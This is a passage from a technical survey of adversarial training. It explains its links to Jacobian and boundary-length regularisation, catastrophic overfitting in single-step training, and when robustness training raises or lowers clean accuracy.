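Given the first and last conditions, the two objectives are equal almost by definition, because inside one linear region the logits change by exactly $J\Delta x$. The unbounded step size matters for the theorem's other claim, that the attack and the power method pass through the same sequence of perturbations. Neither is guaranteed to reach the true maximum, and for some pairs of norms, including an $\ell_\infty$ attack with an $\ell_2$ distance on the logits, computing the operator norm is NP-hard.

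The condition on the loss is more restrictive than it looks. An attack that compares two outputs of the network doesn't use the label, so the penalty in the theorem doesn't depend on how well the network fits the example and has no counterpart to the cross term.

Most adversarial training attacks the cross-entropy loss, which uses the label. Roth and colleagues derived the direction in which this attack pushes the logits, but did not prove that training against it is equivalent to data-dependent regularisation. They also left open what happens when perturbations cross into other linear regions, because the effect of each crossing depends on the network's weights.

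A two-class example shows how cross-entropy differs. With the same $J$ and the first class as the correct label, the attack increases the loss by lowering the first logit relative to the second. The most effective direction is $(-3,1)$, which reduces the gap between the logits by 3.16 per unit of perturbation, while the direction of greatest stretch, $(-1,0)$, reduces it by 3. The operator norm penalises large changes to the logits, whether or not they bring the network closer to a mistake.

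Roth and colleagues argue that training against single-step attacks is weak because one round of the power method poorly approximates the direction of greatest stretch. But with two classes and a locally linear network, a single gradient step on the cross-entropy loss already gives the exact worst-case perturbation. In that setting, single-step training can fail only if the network stops being locally linear.

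### What happens to the Jacobian on CIFAR-10

Roth and colleagues tested how far the correspondence extends beyond the theorem's conditions. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network in four ways: normally, adversarially, with a penalty on the Jacobian's largest singular value at each training input, and with a global penalty on the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix. They tuned the strength of both penalties so that clean test accuracy matched the adversarially trained network's.

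At 200 random test images, adversarial training and the local penalty had both substantially reduced the singular values of the Jacobian. The global penalty had almost no effect compared with normal training. (Wen and colleagues connected a similar smoothing of networks with less confident predictions in 2020.)

Accuracy under attack followed the same pattern. The curves for adversarial training and the local penalty coincided as the attack radius grew, both in the seven-layer network and in a larger residual network. The global penalty gave little protection, which is consistent with Bietti and colleagues' experiments.

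Roth and colleagues also measured the size of the linear regions by counting how many units stay active when noise is added to an input. Adversarial training and the local penalty both enlarged the regions around test images, but neither had an effect around random points far from any real image. This is direct evidence that the penalty acts near the data.

The perturbations in these experiments were large enough to cross region boundaries, so the theorem did not strictly apply. The correspondence still held because the trained networks stayed nearly linear out to about the training radius. But this near-linearity was produced by adversarial training with a ten-step attack. With a weaker attack, the network can become strongly curved, as the experiments on single-step training below show.

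### The length of the decision boundary

For 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the effect of an attack can be described exactly without assuming a small radius or a locally linear model. Suppose the inputs lie on a line and the classifier outputs class 0 to the left of a threshold and class 1 to the right. An attack cannot increase the loss on a misclassified example, and it can turn a correct answer into a mistake only if the example lies within $\delta$ of the threshold. The error under attack is therefore the ordinary error plus the share of examples that are correctly classified but lie within $\delta$ of the threshold.

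Suppose class 0 has examples at $-3$, $-1.5$ and $-0.2$, class 1 has examples at $0.2$, $2$ and $3$, and the attack radius is 0.5. A threshold at 0 classifies every example correctly, but the attack can push the examples at $-0.2$ and $0.2$ across it, so the error under attack is 1/3. A threshold at $-0.75$ misclassifies the example at $-0.2$, but the attack can't change any other prediction, so the error under attack is 1/6. Adversarial training favours the second threshold because it lies in a gap in the data.

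If a classifier has several thresholds, the examples near each of them add to the penalty. In two dimensions, the boundary between the classes is a curve, and the penalty counts the correctly classified examples in a strip along it. A longer boundary therefore increases the penalty if the data are equally dense everywhere.

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray proved the general version in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to class 1 and $A^c$ the rest. Let $w_0$ and $w_1$ be the shares of the two classes, and $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ the distributions of their inputs. Then

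$$\text{error under attack}=\text{ordinary error}+\delta\,\mathrm{Per}_\delta(A),$$

$$\mathrm{Per}_\delta(A)=\frac{w_0}{\delta}\,\rho_0\{x\in A^c:\mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\delta\}+\frac{w_1}{\delta}\,\rho_1\{x\in A:\mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\delta\}.$$

The first term measures how much of class 0 lies in the strip just outside $A$, and the second how much of class 1 lies in the strip just inside. The identity holds for any radius, any way of measuring distance and any data distribution, including a finite training set.

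Bungert and Stinson showed that if the class densities are continuous, the penalty becomes the length of the boundary, weighted by the local data density, as the radius shrinks to zero. Under further conditions, adversarial training converges in this limit to a classifier with the smallest weighted boundary among those with the lowest ordinary error. Similarly, the minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression has the smallest norm among the solutions that fit the training data exactly.

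Densities that jump behave differently. Suppose the classes are equally common, with class 1 spread evenly from $-1$ to 0 and class 0 spread evenly from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0, the attack can flip examples on both sides, and the error under attack is $\delta$. Moving the threshold right by up to $\delta$ leaves this error unchanged, because errors under attack rise in class 0 and fall by the same amount in class 1. But the ordinary error rises from zero to as much as $\delta/2$. The adversarial objective therefore has the same value for a perfect classifier as for one that makes avoidable mistakes.

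At larger radii the best boundary can move a long way. Let class 0 be twice as common as class 1, and let both be Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and means $-1$ and 1. Setting the derivative of the error under attack to zero puts the best threshold at

$$\frac{\ln 2}{2(1-\delta)}.$$

This is 0.35 without an attack, 0.69 at a radius of 0.5 and 3.47 at a radius of 0.9. At a radius of 1 or more, the best classifier assigns every input to class 0. Linear regression has a similar cut-off, above which all the weights are zero.

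García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, derived equations for this movement. In one dimension, each threshold follows its own differential equation. Under mild conditions and for small radii, following these equations from the classifier with the lowest ordinary error leads to the best classifier under attack. In higher dimensions, the equation resembles mean curvature flow, which smooths a boundary by moving it fastest where it bends most.

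Bungert, García Trillos and Murray also proved that under Euclidean attacks some optimal classifier has a smooth boundary, even if the data come from a finite sample, but other optimal classifiers can be far less regular. For example, Li and Li's patched classifier outputs the correct label in a ball around every training input. No training input lies within $\delta$ of its boundary, so the penalty on the training set is zero, however long and convoluted the boundary is elsewhere. The theorem also allows any set $A$ as a classifier, whereas a real network can represent only some sets and trains on a smooth loss that also depends on its confidence.

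### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Each step of an attack requires additional passes through the network, so multi-step adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes only one step. It moves every input coordinate by $\delta$ in the direction that increases the loss. If the input gradient is constant throughout the ball, this step is the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation, and the first-order penalty is also exact.

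Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that networks trained this way can suddenly lose all their robustness to multi-step attacks, and called the failure catastrophic overfitting. Whether it happened depended on where the attack started and how far it moved. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and tested them with a 50-step attack:

| Start of the attack | Step size | Typical change per coordinate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
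|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training input | 8/255 | 8.0/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random point in the ball | 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random point in the ball | 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random point in the ball | 16/255 | 8.0/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit of a random start to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argued that a random start mainly shortens the perturbations. The root-mean-square change in the middle column of the table comes from their formula. Both failed runs used full-length perturbations.

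Their experiments support this explanation. Starting from the training input without randomness and taking a step of 7/255 gave 45.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.6% with a random start. Another test used a multi-step attack but forced every coordinate to change by the full 8/255, which removed much of the variety. Training still worked, with 50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for the ordinary multi-step attack.

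Shorter perturbations help because the gradient can change less over a shorter distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this change using gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an example and the input gradient at a random point in the ball around it. Gradient alignment equals 1 if the loss is linear within the ball and is near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In one run, around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to zero while accuracy under the single-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment also fell sharply. Until then, the average loss under the multi-step attack had never been more than 5% higher than under the single-step attack.

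Single-step training lowers the loss at one point on the edge of the ball. While the network is nearly linear, this also lowers the loss everywhere else in the ball. But the network can also lower the loss at that point by becoming nonlinear between that point and the training input, and then the penalty no longer measures the worst case. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced this failure even in a network with one convolutional layer, where a single filter was enough to make the function strongly nonlinear around the inputs.

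*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to a weak attack rather than to the training set, and also reports it for another one-step attack. Robust overfitting can occur even when the training attack stays strong.

A larger radius makes the problem worse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, a random start raised the largest radius at which single-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 the final network had no robustness left. At 16/255, even stopping training before the collapse gave only 22.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 30.7% for training with a ten-step attack. They proposed a penalty on low gradient alignment, which prevented the collapse at larger radii and narrowed the gap to multi-step training.

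### Curvature in newer experiments

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) supports the connection with curvature and shows that the safe radius depends on the data. In its tests, a collapsed network trained at 8/255 resisted a single-step attack of size 6/255 but failed against one of only 2/255. A linear function could not behave this way, because a longer step in the same direction would always do more damage.

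Their method adjusts the attack's step size to the curvature, which it estimates by comparing the slope of the loss along the attack direction at the start and end of a step. If the slope has dropped by half over a step of length $\alpha$, and keeps dropping at the same rate, the loss peaks at $2\alpha$, and a longer step would overshoot. If the slope has not dropped, the method uses the largest step allowed. Training already computes both gradients, so the check adds almost no computation.

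On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation radius of 8/255, the adaptive method used the largest step almost throughout training, which suggests that the loss stayed close to linear. On PathMNIST, a collection of images of human tissue, it repeatedly shortened the step. It reached 35.5% accuracy there under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, while two earlier single-step methods that work on CIFAR-10 both ended with about 1.9%. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to PathMNIST's finer textures and smaller distances between classes, which make a radius of 8/255 effectively larger.

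They also credit the variety of the perturbations, but their own test of the method's components gives little support for that. Removing the random variation in step size lowered accuracy under a ten-step attack only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adjustment for curvature lowered it to 17.2%. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that step length matters more than randomness.

The adaptive method also avoided collapse in wide residual networks and a vision transformer, with the same settings throughout. This is encouraging for newer architectures, but the main comparisons all use a radius of 8/255, so they give little information about larger radii.

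Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a collapse in accuracy under attack, measuring every 25 to 100 batches (a batch is the small group of examples used for one weight update). The drop took about 75 batches. Over a 100-batch window, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the single-step and multi-step attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The training attack had become useless, so the network was in effect training on clean data, without the regularisation.

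Pan also compared the collapsed weights with a still-robust running average of the weights from earlier in training. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. The single-step objective therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back to the robust ones.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when robustness on held-out data drops sharply. The training objective is close to the one in Roth and colleagues' theorem. It adds two penalties to the clean loss, one on the squared distance between clean and attacked logits and one on how these differences are distributed across a batch. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for this method and four others from the same benchmark, all with 18-layer residual networks. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small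 photographs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| Single step, gradient alignment penalty | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Single step, Pan's penalties and resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Multi-step, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Plain single-step training scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the most robust version of the network from each run. With explicit penalties on how the logits change near the data, single-step training matches the best multi-step result on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeds it on the other two datasets. This is good evidence that a local penalty can provide most of the robustness gained from training with a stronger attack.

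But the penalties did not keep the network locally linear in every run. Two of the four CIFAR-10 runs without resets collapsed, and none of the four with resets did, though Pan notes that four successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. In one other run, robustness disappeared on the test images but stayed high on the held-out images, so nothing triggered a reset.

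## Why does adversarial training lower clean accuracy in some cases and raise it in others?

Shrinking a model's weights makes them less sensitive to chance patterns in the training data, but it also moves them away from their true values. Suppose a weight's true value is 1 and ordinary training estimates it without bias and with variance $1/n$. With 10 examples, the expected squared error is 0.1. Multiplying the estimate by 0.9 cuts the variance to 0.081 and adds a squared bias of 0.01, so the error falls to 0.091. With 100 examples, the same shrinkage raises the error from 0.01 to 0.0181. The shrunken and original estimates have equal error at 19 examples.

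In adversarial training the amount of shrinkage varies with the data. In the earlier Gaussian example, with true weights of length 1 and a radius of 0.1, the effective ridge parameter was 0.091 when the label noise had standard deviation 1, and 0.32 when it had standard deviation 3. If the features are independent and there are many more examples than features, a ridge penalty $\lambda$ lowers clean error when

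$$\frac{\sigma^2p}{n}>\frac{\lambda}{2+\lambda},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the number of features. The left side is the error of ordinary least squares. By this rough calculation, adversarial training helps up to about 23 examples per feature in the first case and about 65 in the second. Beyond that it hurts, because at a fixed radius the penalty does not fade as data accumulate.

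### Few and many examples in linear regression

In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) calculated the exact clean error for independent Gaussian features and an $\ell_2$ attack, in the limit where the number of examples $n$ and the number of features $p$ grow at a fixed ratio $n/p$. They used a comparison theorem for Gaussian processes to replace the random input matrix with two random vectors, which reduces the training problem to an optimisation over five numbers. Simulations with 1,000 features agreed closely with the result.

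When there were fewer examples than features, clean error fell as the radius rose from zero to a moderate value. It fell most steeply when $n/p$ was close to 1, where ordinary least squares is least stable. If the noise and the signal are equally strong, the excess error of least squares is about $1/(n/p-1)$ for $n>p$, which is 10 at 1.1 examples per feature, 1 at 2 and 0.11 at 10. At 10 examples per feature, even the best ridge penalty would reduce this error by only about 0.01. At this ratio, Javanmard and colleagues found that clean error barely changed as the radius first increased from zero, and then rose.

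They also plotted clean error against $p/n$. In ordinary least squares, the error peaks where the number of features equals the number of examples and falls again as more features are added, a pattern known as double descent. Adversarial training showed the same pattern, but the peak moved towards more features as the radius grew. The interpolation threshold from the section on equivalent solutions may explain this shift, because at a larger radius the model needs more features before it can fit the noisy labels with weights small enough for interpolation to minimise the adversarial training loss.

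### Training-set size in neural networks

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018) trained networks on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with its classes merged into broad groups such as dogs and birds. With few training images, adversarial training against an $\ell_2$ attack raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, this benefit disappeared, and the adversarially trained networks eventually became less accurate than ordinary ones. On the full datasets, clean accuracy fell as the attack radius increased.

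The bias-variance argument predicts this pattern, but Tsipras and colleagues explain the early benefit slightly differently. They treat adversarial training as data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training examples with their labels unchanged. A good digit classifier should ignore small changes to the pixels, so training on altered images supplies information that a small dataset lacks. They suggest that this invariance matters less for photographs, which would explain the weaker benefit on the other two collections.

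*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) later reported a different result on CIFAR-10. It compared ordinary training with adversarial training against an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Adversarial training raised clean error most when the training set was small, and the gap narrowed as the training set grew. A fixed amount of shrinkage would do the opposite. The two experiments used different attack norms and also differed in other training details, so we can't tell from them which difference explains the conflicting results. But a small training set is clearly not enough to guarantee that adversarial training will be beneficial.

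Pan's 2026 experiment, described in the previous section, gives more recent evidence that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy normally rises during training, but it jumped quickly when the single-step attack stopped working, which suggests that the attack had been keeping it low.

### How more data can make the gap wider

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that the gap between adversarial and ordinary training need not close, however large the dataset. They studied classifiers whose inputs are Gaussian, centred on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. The loss is the negative of the margin, and each weight must lie between $-W$ and $W$.

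With one feature, ordinary training looks at $u$, the average of $y_ix_i$ over the training set, and sets the weight to $W$ if $u$ is positive or $-W$ if it is negative. An $\ell_\infty$ attack subtracts $\delta|w|$ from every margin, so adversarial training maximises

$$uw-\delta|w|.$$

The best weight is the same as in ordinary training when $|u| > \delta$ and zero when $|u| < \delta$. The published proof gives $-W$ when $u$ lies between 0 and $\delta$, which is wrong because a weight of zero has a lower adversarial loss. Correcting this halves the stated gap but does not change the main conclusions about how the gap grows.

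The table shows the expected clean margin for $\mu=1$, $W=1$ and noise of standard deviation 2, calculated from the corrected solution. Higher is better.

| Training examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial, $\delta=0.8$ | Adversarial, $\delta=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

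At a radius of 0.8, the gap to ordinary training grows to about 0.30 at 25 examples and then closes. The feature's true strength is 1, so with enough data $u$ almost always exceeds the radius and training keeps the feature. At a radius of 1.2, the gap keeps growing as examples are added. Noise often pushes $u$ above 1.2 when there are few examples, so training keeps the feature, but with more examples $u$ settles near 1 and training reliably discards the feature even though it is useful on clean inputs.

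In the last column, the adversarially trained model's own clean performance also gets worse with more data. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, proved that this happens when the radius exceeds every feature's strength and the dataset is large enough. They also claimed that at slightly smaller radii the loss falls, rises and then falls again. That claim relies on the same mistaken formula, and with the correct one the loss only falls. Their simulations that counted mistakes instead of using the linear loss did show a rise followed by a fall, and the formula error does not affect those simulations.

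Adversarial training never beats ordinary training in this model, even with a single example, because the loss is linear in the weight. The expected loss therefore depends only on the average weight, so shrinkage can't lower it by reducing variance. Under squared loss, variance in the weight does raise the expected loss, so shrinkage can help. Chen and colleagues found a large benefit in a regression with one Gaussian feature and one training example. Ordinary least squares sets the weight to $y/x$, which is so unstable when $x$ is close to zero that its expected squared error is infinite. By the earlier one-example calculation, adversarial training returns $y/x$ only if $|x|>\delta$, and otherwise returns zero. With a radius of $\delta=0.1$, a true weight of 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, this cuts the expected squared error from infinity to about 7.1.

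The benefit depends on having inputs near zero. Chen and colleagues drew inputs from a Poisson distribution with mean 5 and added 1, so no input was smaller than 1. They proved that adversarial training then does no better than least squares with a single example, provided the true weight has an absolute value of at least 1.

The input distribution also affects which radii are harmful. In the regression experiments of Min and colleagues, more data started to increase the adversarially trained model's clean error at a radius between 0.6 and 0.8 for Gaussian inputs, and between 4 and 7 for Poisson inputs. They suggest that Gaussian inputs become crowded as data accumulate, whereas Poisson inputs always stay at least 1 apart. The scale of the inputs is a simpler explanation. With unlimited data, the formula for the zero solution gives a cut-off of 0.89 for the Gaussian inputs and 6.8 for the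 Poisson inputs. Near those radii, more data mainly makes training shrink the weight almost to zero more reliably.

### When the best robust model is a different model

Even with unlimited data, the model that does best under attack may differ from the one that does best on clean inputs, as in the earlier Gaussian example.

Javanmard and colleagues derived all the optimal trade-offs between clean and adversarial error for linear regression with independent Gaussian features. The weights that achieve each trade-off are a scaled-down copy of the true weights. The table gives three examples for an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.5, with equal noise and signal strength.

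| Weights | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Shrunk by 26% | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| Shrunk by 48% | 1.23 | 1.76 |

The first 26% of shrinkage adds 0.07 to the clean error and removes 0.24 from the error under attack. Increasing the shrinkage to 48% adds another 0.16 to the clean error but removes only about 0.05 from the error under attack. Javanmard and colleagues also proved that varying the radius in adversarial training traces out this whole trade-off curve as the number of examples per feature grows. No other linear predictor could do better on both errors at once than those on the curve.

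Regression shrinks all the weights evenly in this case, but a classifier may have to drop particular features. Tsipras and colleagues built an example with one strong feature, which equals the label ($+1$ or $-1$) 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean 0.03 times the label. Each is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore relies on the weak features.

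An $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from $0.03$ to $-0.03$ times the label. Their average then predicts the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature barely changes, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can avoid this conflict. After the attack, the weak features of examples from class $+1$ have the same distribution as those of clean examples from class $-1$. Only the strong feature's distribution differs, and any given value is at most 19 times as common in one group as in the other (95% against 5%). If a classifier correctly labels an attacked input $+1$, it would mislabel the same input as a clean example from class $-1$. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19 times its clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy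 under this attack.

The $\ell_1$ penalty from an $\ell_\infty$ attack explains which features adversarial training drops, because the penalty is large for a classifier that spreads its weight over 10,000 features. Tsipras and colleagues saw features dropped in the same way in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. They also got a robust classifier by ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy but made it less robust.

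How far this applies to real images is disputed. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose perturbations too small for people to notice, so humans are an example of a classifier that is both accurate and robust. They also find that the gap on CIFAR-10 narrows with more data, which suggests that it might eventually disappear. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Even if a perfect robust classifier exists, a model in practice may get part of its accuracy from such features, and would lose that accuracy under adversarial training.

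If the radius is larger than the distance between the classes, adversarial training can teach a classifier to make mistakes. In one version of an example from Min and colleagues, there are $N$ columns, each containing a positive point at height 0.2 and a negative point at height $-0.2$. The classifier learns a threshold for each column and labels everything above it positive. Before training, every threshold is zero and the classifier makes no mistakes.

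Now let the attack radius be 0.45. The attack can push a positive training point down to $-0.25$, so the threshold has to move below that height. The negative point in the same column is at $-0.2$, which is now on the positive side. Each column that appears in the training set therefore contributes one error, and the expected clean error after $n$ examples is

$$\frac12\left[1-\left(1-\frac1N\right)^n\right].$$

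The clean error rises from 0 towards 50% as data accumulate. With a radius below 0.4, the distance between the two points, it stays at zero for any number of examples. This case is artificial, but it shows that the training objective itself can require the wrong answer, so clean error need not come from too little data or too simple a model.

### Harm from weights that grow

Clean accuracy can fall without shrinkage. Raghunathan and colleagues studied linear regression without label noise, using only perturbations that leave the true output unchanged, so the true weights make no errors on clean or perturbed inputs. They fitted the original and perturbed points exactly with the smallest possible weights, and found that adding correctly labelled perturbed points can still increase the clean error.

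Suppose the true weights are $(1,0,1)$ and the only training input is $(0,0,1)$, with label 1. The minimum-norm solution is $(0,0,1)$. Adding the perturbed input $(1,1,0)$, whose correct label is also 1, forces the first two weights to sum to 1. The smallest such weights are 0.5 each, so the new solution is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1)$. This moves the first weight towards its true value of 1 and the second away from its true value of 0.

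If the first two features are independent with mean zero and variances 1 and 10, the clean error rises from 1 to 2.75. The improvement in the first weight matters little because that feature varies much less, while the squared error in the second weight is multiplied by 10. The length of the weight vector also rises, from 1 to 1.22. In general, adding a point to fit can never reduce the minimum norm.

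The general formula separates a benefit from a possible cost. Let $v$ be the part of the true weights that the extra points reveal and $w$ the part that remains unknown, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. The clean error then falls by

$$v^\top\Sigma v+2w^\top\Sigma v.$$

The first term is never negative, but the second can be negative when the features have different variances or are correlated. In the example, $v=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$ and $w=(0.5,\,-0.5,\,0)$, so the terms are 2.75 and $-4.5$, and the error rises by 1.75. If all features are independent with the same variance, the second term is zero and extra points cannot raise the error.

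This mechanism does not apply directly to a linear model under a norm-limited attack, because such an attack always includes perturbations that change the true output. It is more relevant to flexible models, which can fit a training point and its neighbours without changing much elsewhere. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* illustrates this with a staircase-shaped function. With a few training points, a smooth curve fitted by ordinary training is nearly a straight line and follows the overall rise well. Requiring the curve to be flat around each point makes it fit the individual steps but causes large errors where there are few points. The harm shrinks with more data, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

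The same work proposes removing the harm by robust self-training. An ordinary model first predicts labels for unlabelled inputs, and the robust model then trains on the original data together with these inputs and their predicted labels. In the three-feature example, we can choose the weights that fit both labelled points and otherwise stay as close as possible to the ordinary model's predictions on unlabelled data. These weights are about $(0.91,\,0.09,\,1)$, and their clean error is 0.09. The second feature gets only a small weight because it varies a lot across the unlabelled inputs.

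Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression, robust self-training has clean error no higher than ordinary training and achieves the lowest possible error under attack. On CIFAR-10 with additional unlabelled images, it improved both clean and robust error over ordinary adversarial training at every training-set size they tried, with the largest gains on small labelled sets. If the trade-off arose only because the clean and robust objectives have different best models, this method would not remove it, so some of the accuracy lost in networks must come from limited data.

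### Less confident networks

Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, measured clean accuracy and the gap between training and test loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Both fell as they increased the attack radius. Adversarial training regularises networks in the sense that it shrinks this gap, but it does so by ruling out some of the more accurate networks.

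To find the cause, Wen and colleagues trained a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at three attack radii. At larger radii, the singular values of each layer's weight matrix were generally closer together, so the layer stretched changes in different directions more evenly. The margins on test images (the score of the correct class minus the highest other score) were also more concentrated around zero. Attacks then change the scores less, but so do real differences, such as those between a cat and a dog. They conjecture that the network's middle layers cannot separate these two kinds of change, and so smooth both.

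Low confidence alone does not reduce accuracy, because halving all of a network's scores halves every margin but leaves every predicted class the same. The measurements show that more test images ended up slightly on the wrong side of the boundary, which lowers accuracy. They don't establish that the more even layers caused this, because changing the radius affects the whole network at once.

Galloway and colleagues argue that weight decay regularises better because it doesn't move the training examples. If the perturbation radius is larger than an example's distance to a good boundary, the moved example looks like the other class, and training on it damages a boundary that was already right. They recommend at least reducing the radius during training, and ideally giving each example its own radius based on its distance from the average of its class.

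Their logistic regression on 3s and 7s failed to train at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5, which they present as a sign that adversarial training is unstable. But with pixel values between 0 and 1, that radius lets the attack turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can do better than guessing on such images, so the failure comes from the choice of radius.

In their experiments at a radius of 0.25, adversarial training, an $\ell_1$ penalty and an $\ell_2$ penalty all gave a clean error of about 4%, so these results do not show that weight decay reduces clean accuracy less than adversarial training does. At that clean error, adversarial training gave the most protection against the attack used in training, with an error of 29% under that attack, compared with 43% for the $\ell_1$ penalty and 64% for the $\ell_2$ penalty.

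The case for weight decay is stronger for disturbances that the adversarial training did not cover. On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues compared a four-layer network trained with weight decay to the adversarially trained wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues, which had about 250 times as many parameters. When they randomly swapped 26% of the pixel values, the small network was 63.1% accurate and the large one 31.7%. The large network did better under $\ell_\infty$ attacks up to a radius of about 40/255.

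These networks differ in size, depth and training procedure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay. The small network also had lower clean accuracy than the adversarially trained one. The experiment supports choosing a penalty to suit the expected disturbances, but not the broader claim by Galloway and colleagues that weight decay reduces all generalisation errors.

### Using adversarial training to improve clean accuracy

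Researchers have also used adversarial perturbations when they did not need to defend against an attacker. They can then tune the perturbation radius for clean accuracy, as they would tune a ridge penalty, and a radius that lowers clean accuracy is badly tuned.

Virtual adversarial training, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2015, looks for the small perturbation that changes the model's predicted probabilities most, and penalises that change. It doesn't need the correct label, so it can also use unlabelled examples. This made it useful for tasks with few labels, where the bias-variance argument predicts the largest benefit. Unlike the penalty in ordinary adversarial training, its penalty doesn't depend directly on the residual, because it compares two predictions.

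In 2019, Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed AdvProp, which trains image recognition networks on both clean and adversarial images. It gives each kind its own batch normalisation, the step that rescales a layer's values using averages over the current batch. At test time, the network uses only the normalisation for clean images. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier of the time, by 0.7 percentage points, and larger networks generally gained more.

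Shrinkage alone does not explain this result, because clean accuracy still fell when Tsipras and colleagues mixed clean and adversarial images in each batch without separate normalisation. Separate normalisation seems to let the network learn from adversarial images without handling both kinds in exactly the same way. The larger gains in larger networks fit the bias-variance argument better, because those networks have more capacity to overfit.

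Language models take words as input, and words cannot vary by small amounts, so two methods from 2019 perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. FreeLB, by Chen Zhu and colleagues, runs several attack steps and uses the gradients from all of them to update the weights. SMART, by Haoming Jiang and colleagues, penalises changes in the output when the embeddings move slightly, and limits how far each update can change the model's predictions.

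Both methods improved the results of fine-tuning, which adapts a model trained on general text to a particular task. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the average score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and of the larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. Some GLUE tasks have only a few thousand training examples, far fewer than the number of weights in these models, so regularisation could plausibly help. The models are several generations old, and gains of this size do not show that current language models would benefit.

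Adversarial training can also help after the model moves to a new task. Hadi Salman and colleagues found in 2020 that adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers were less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary ones, but often more accurate after further training on another image dataset. A bias-variance calculation for the original task cannot explain this, because it leaves out any benefit on other tasks. The feature explanation of Tsipras and colleagues fits the result better. In their adversarially trained networks, the pixels that most affected the loss followed visible edges and shapes, whereas in ordinary networks they looked like noise. Features that follow edges and shapes are more likely to be useful on other images, even if dropping the rest lowers accuracy on the original ones.

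## If adversarial training regularises, why do such models overfit on attacked inputs?

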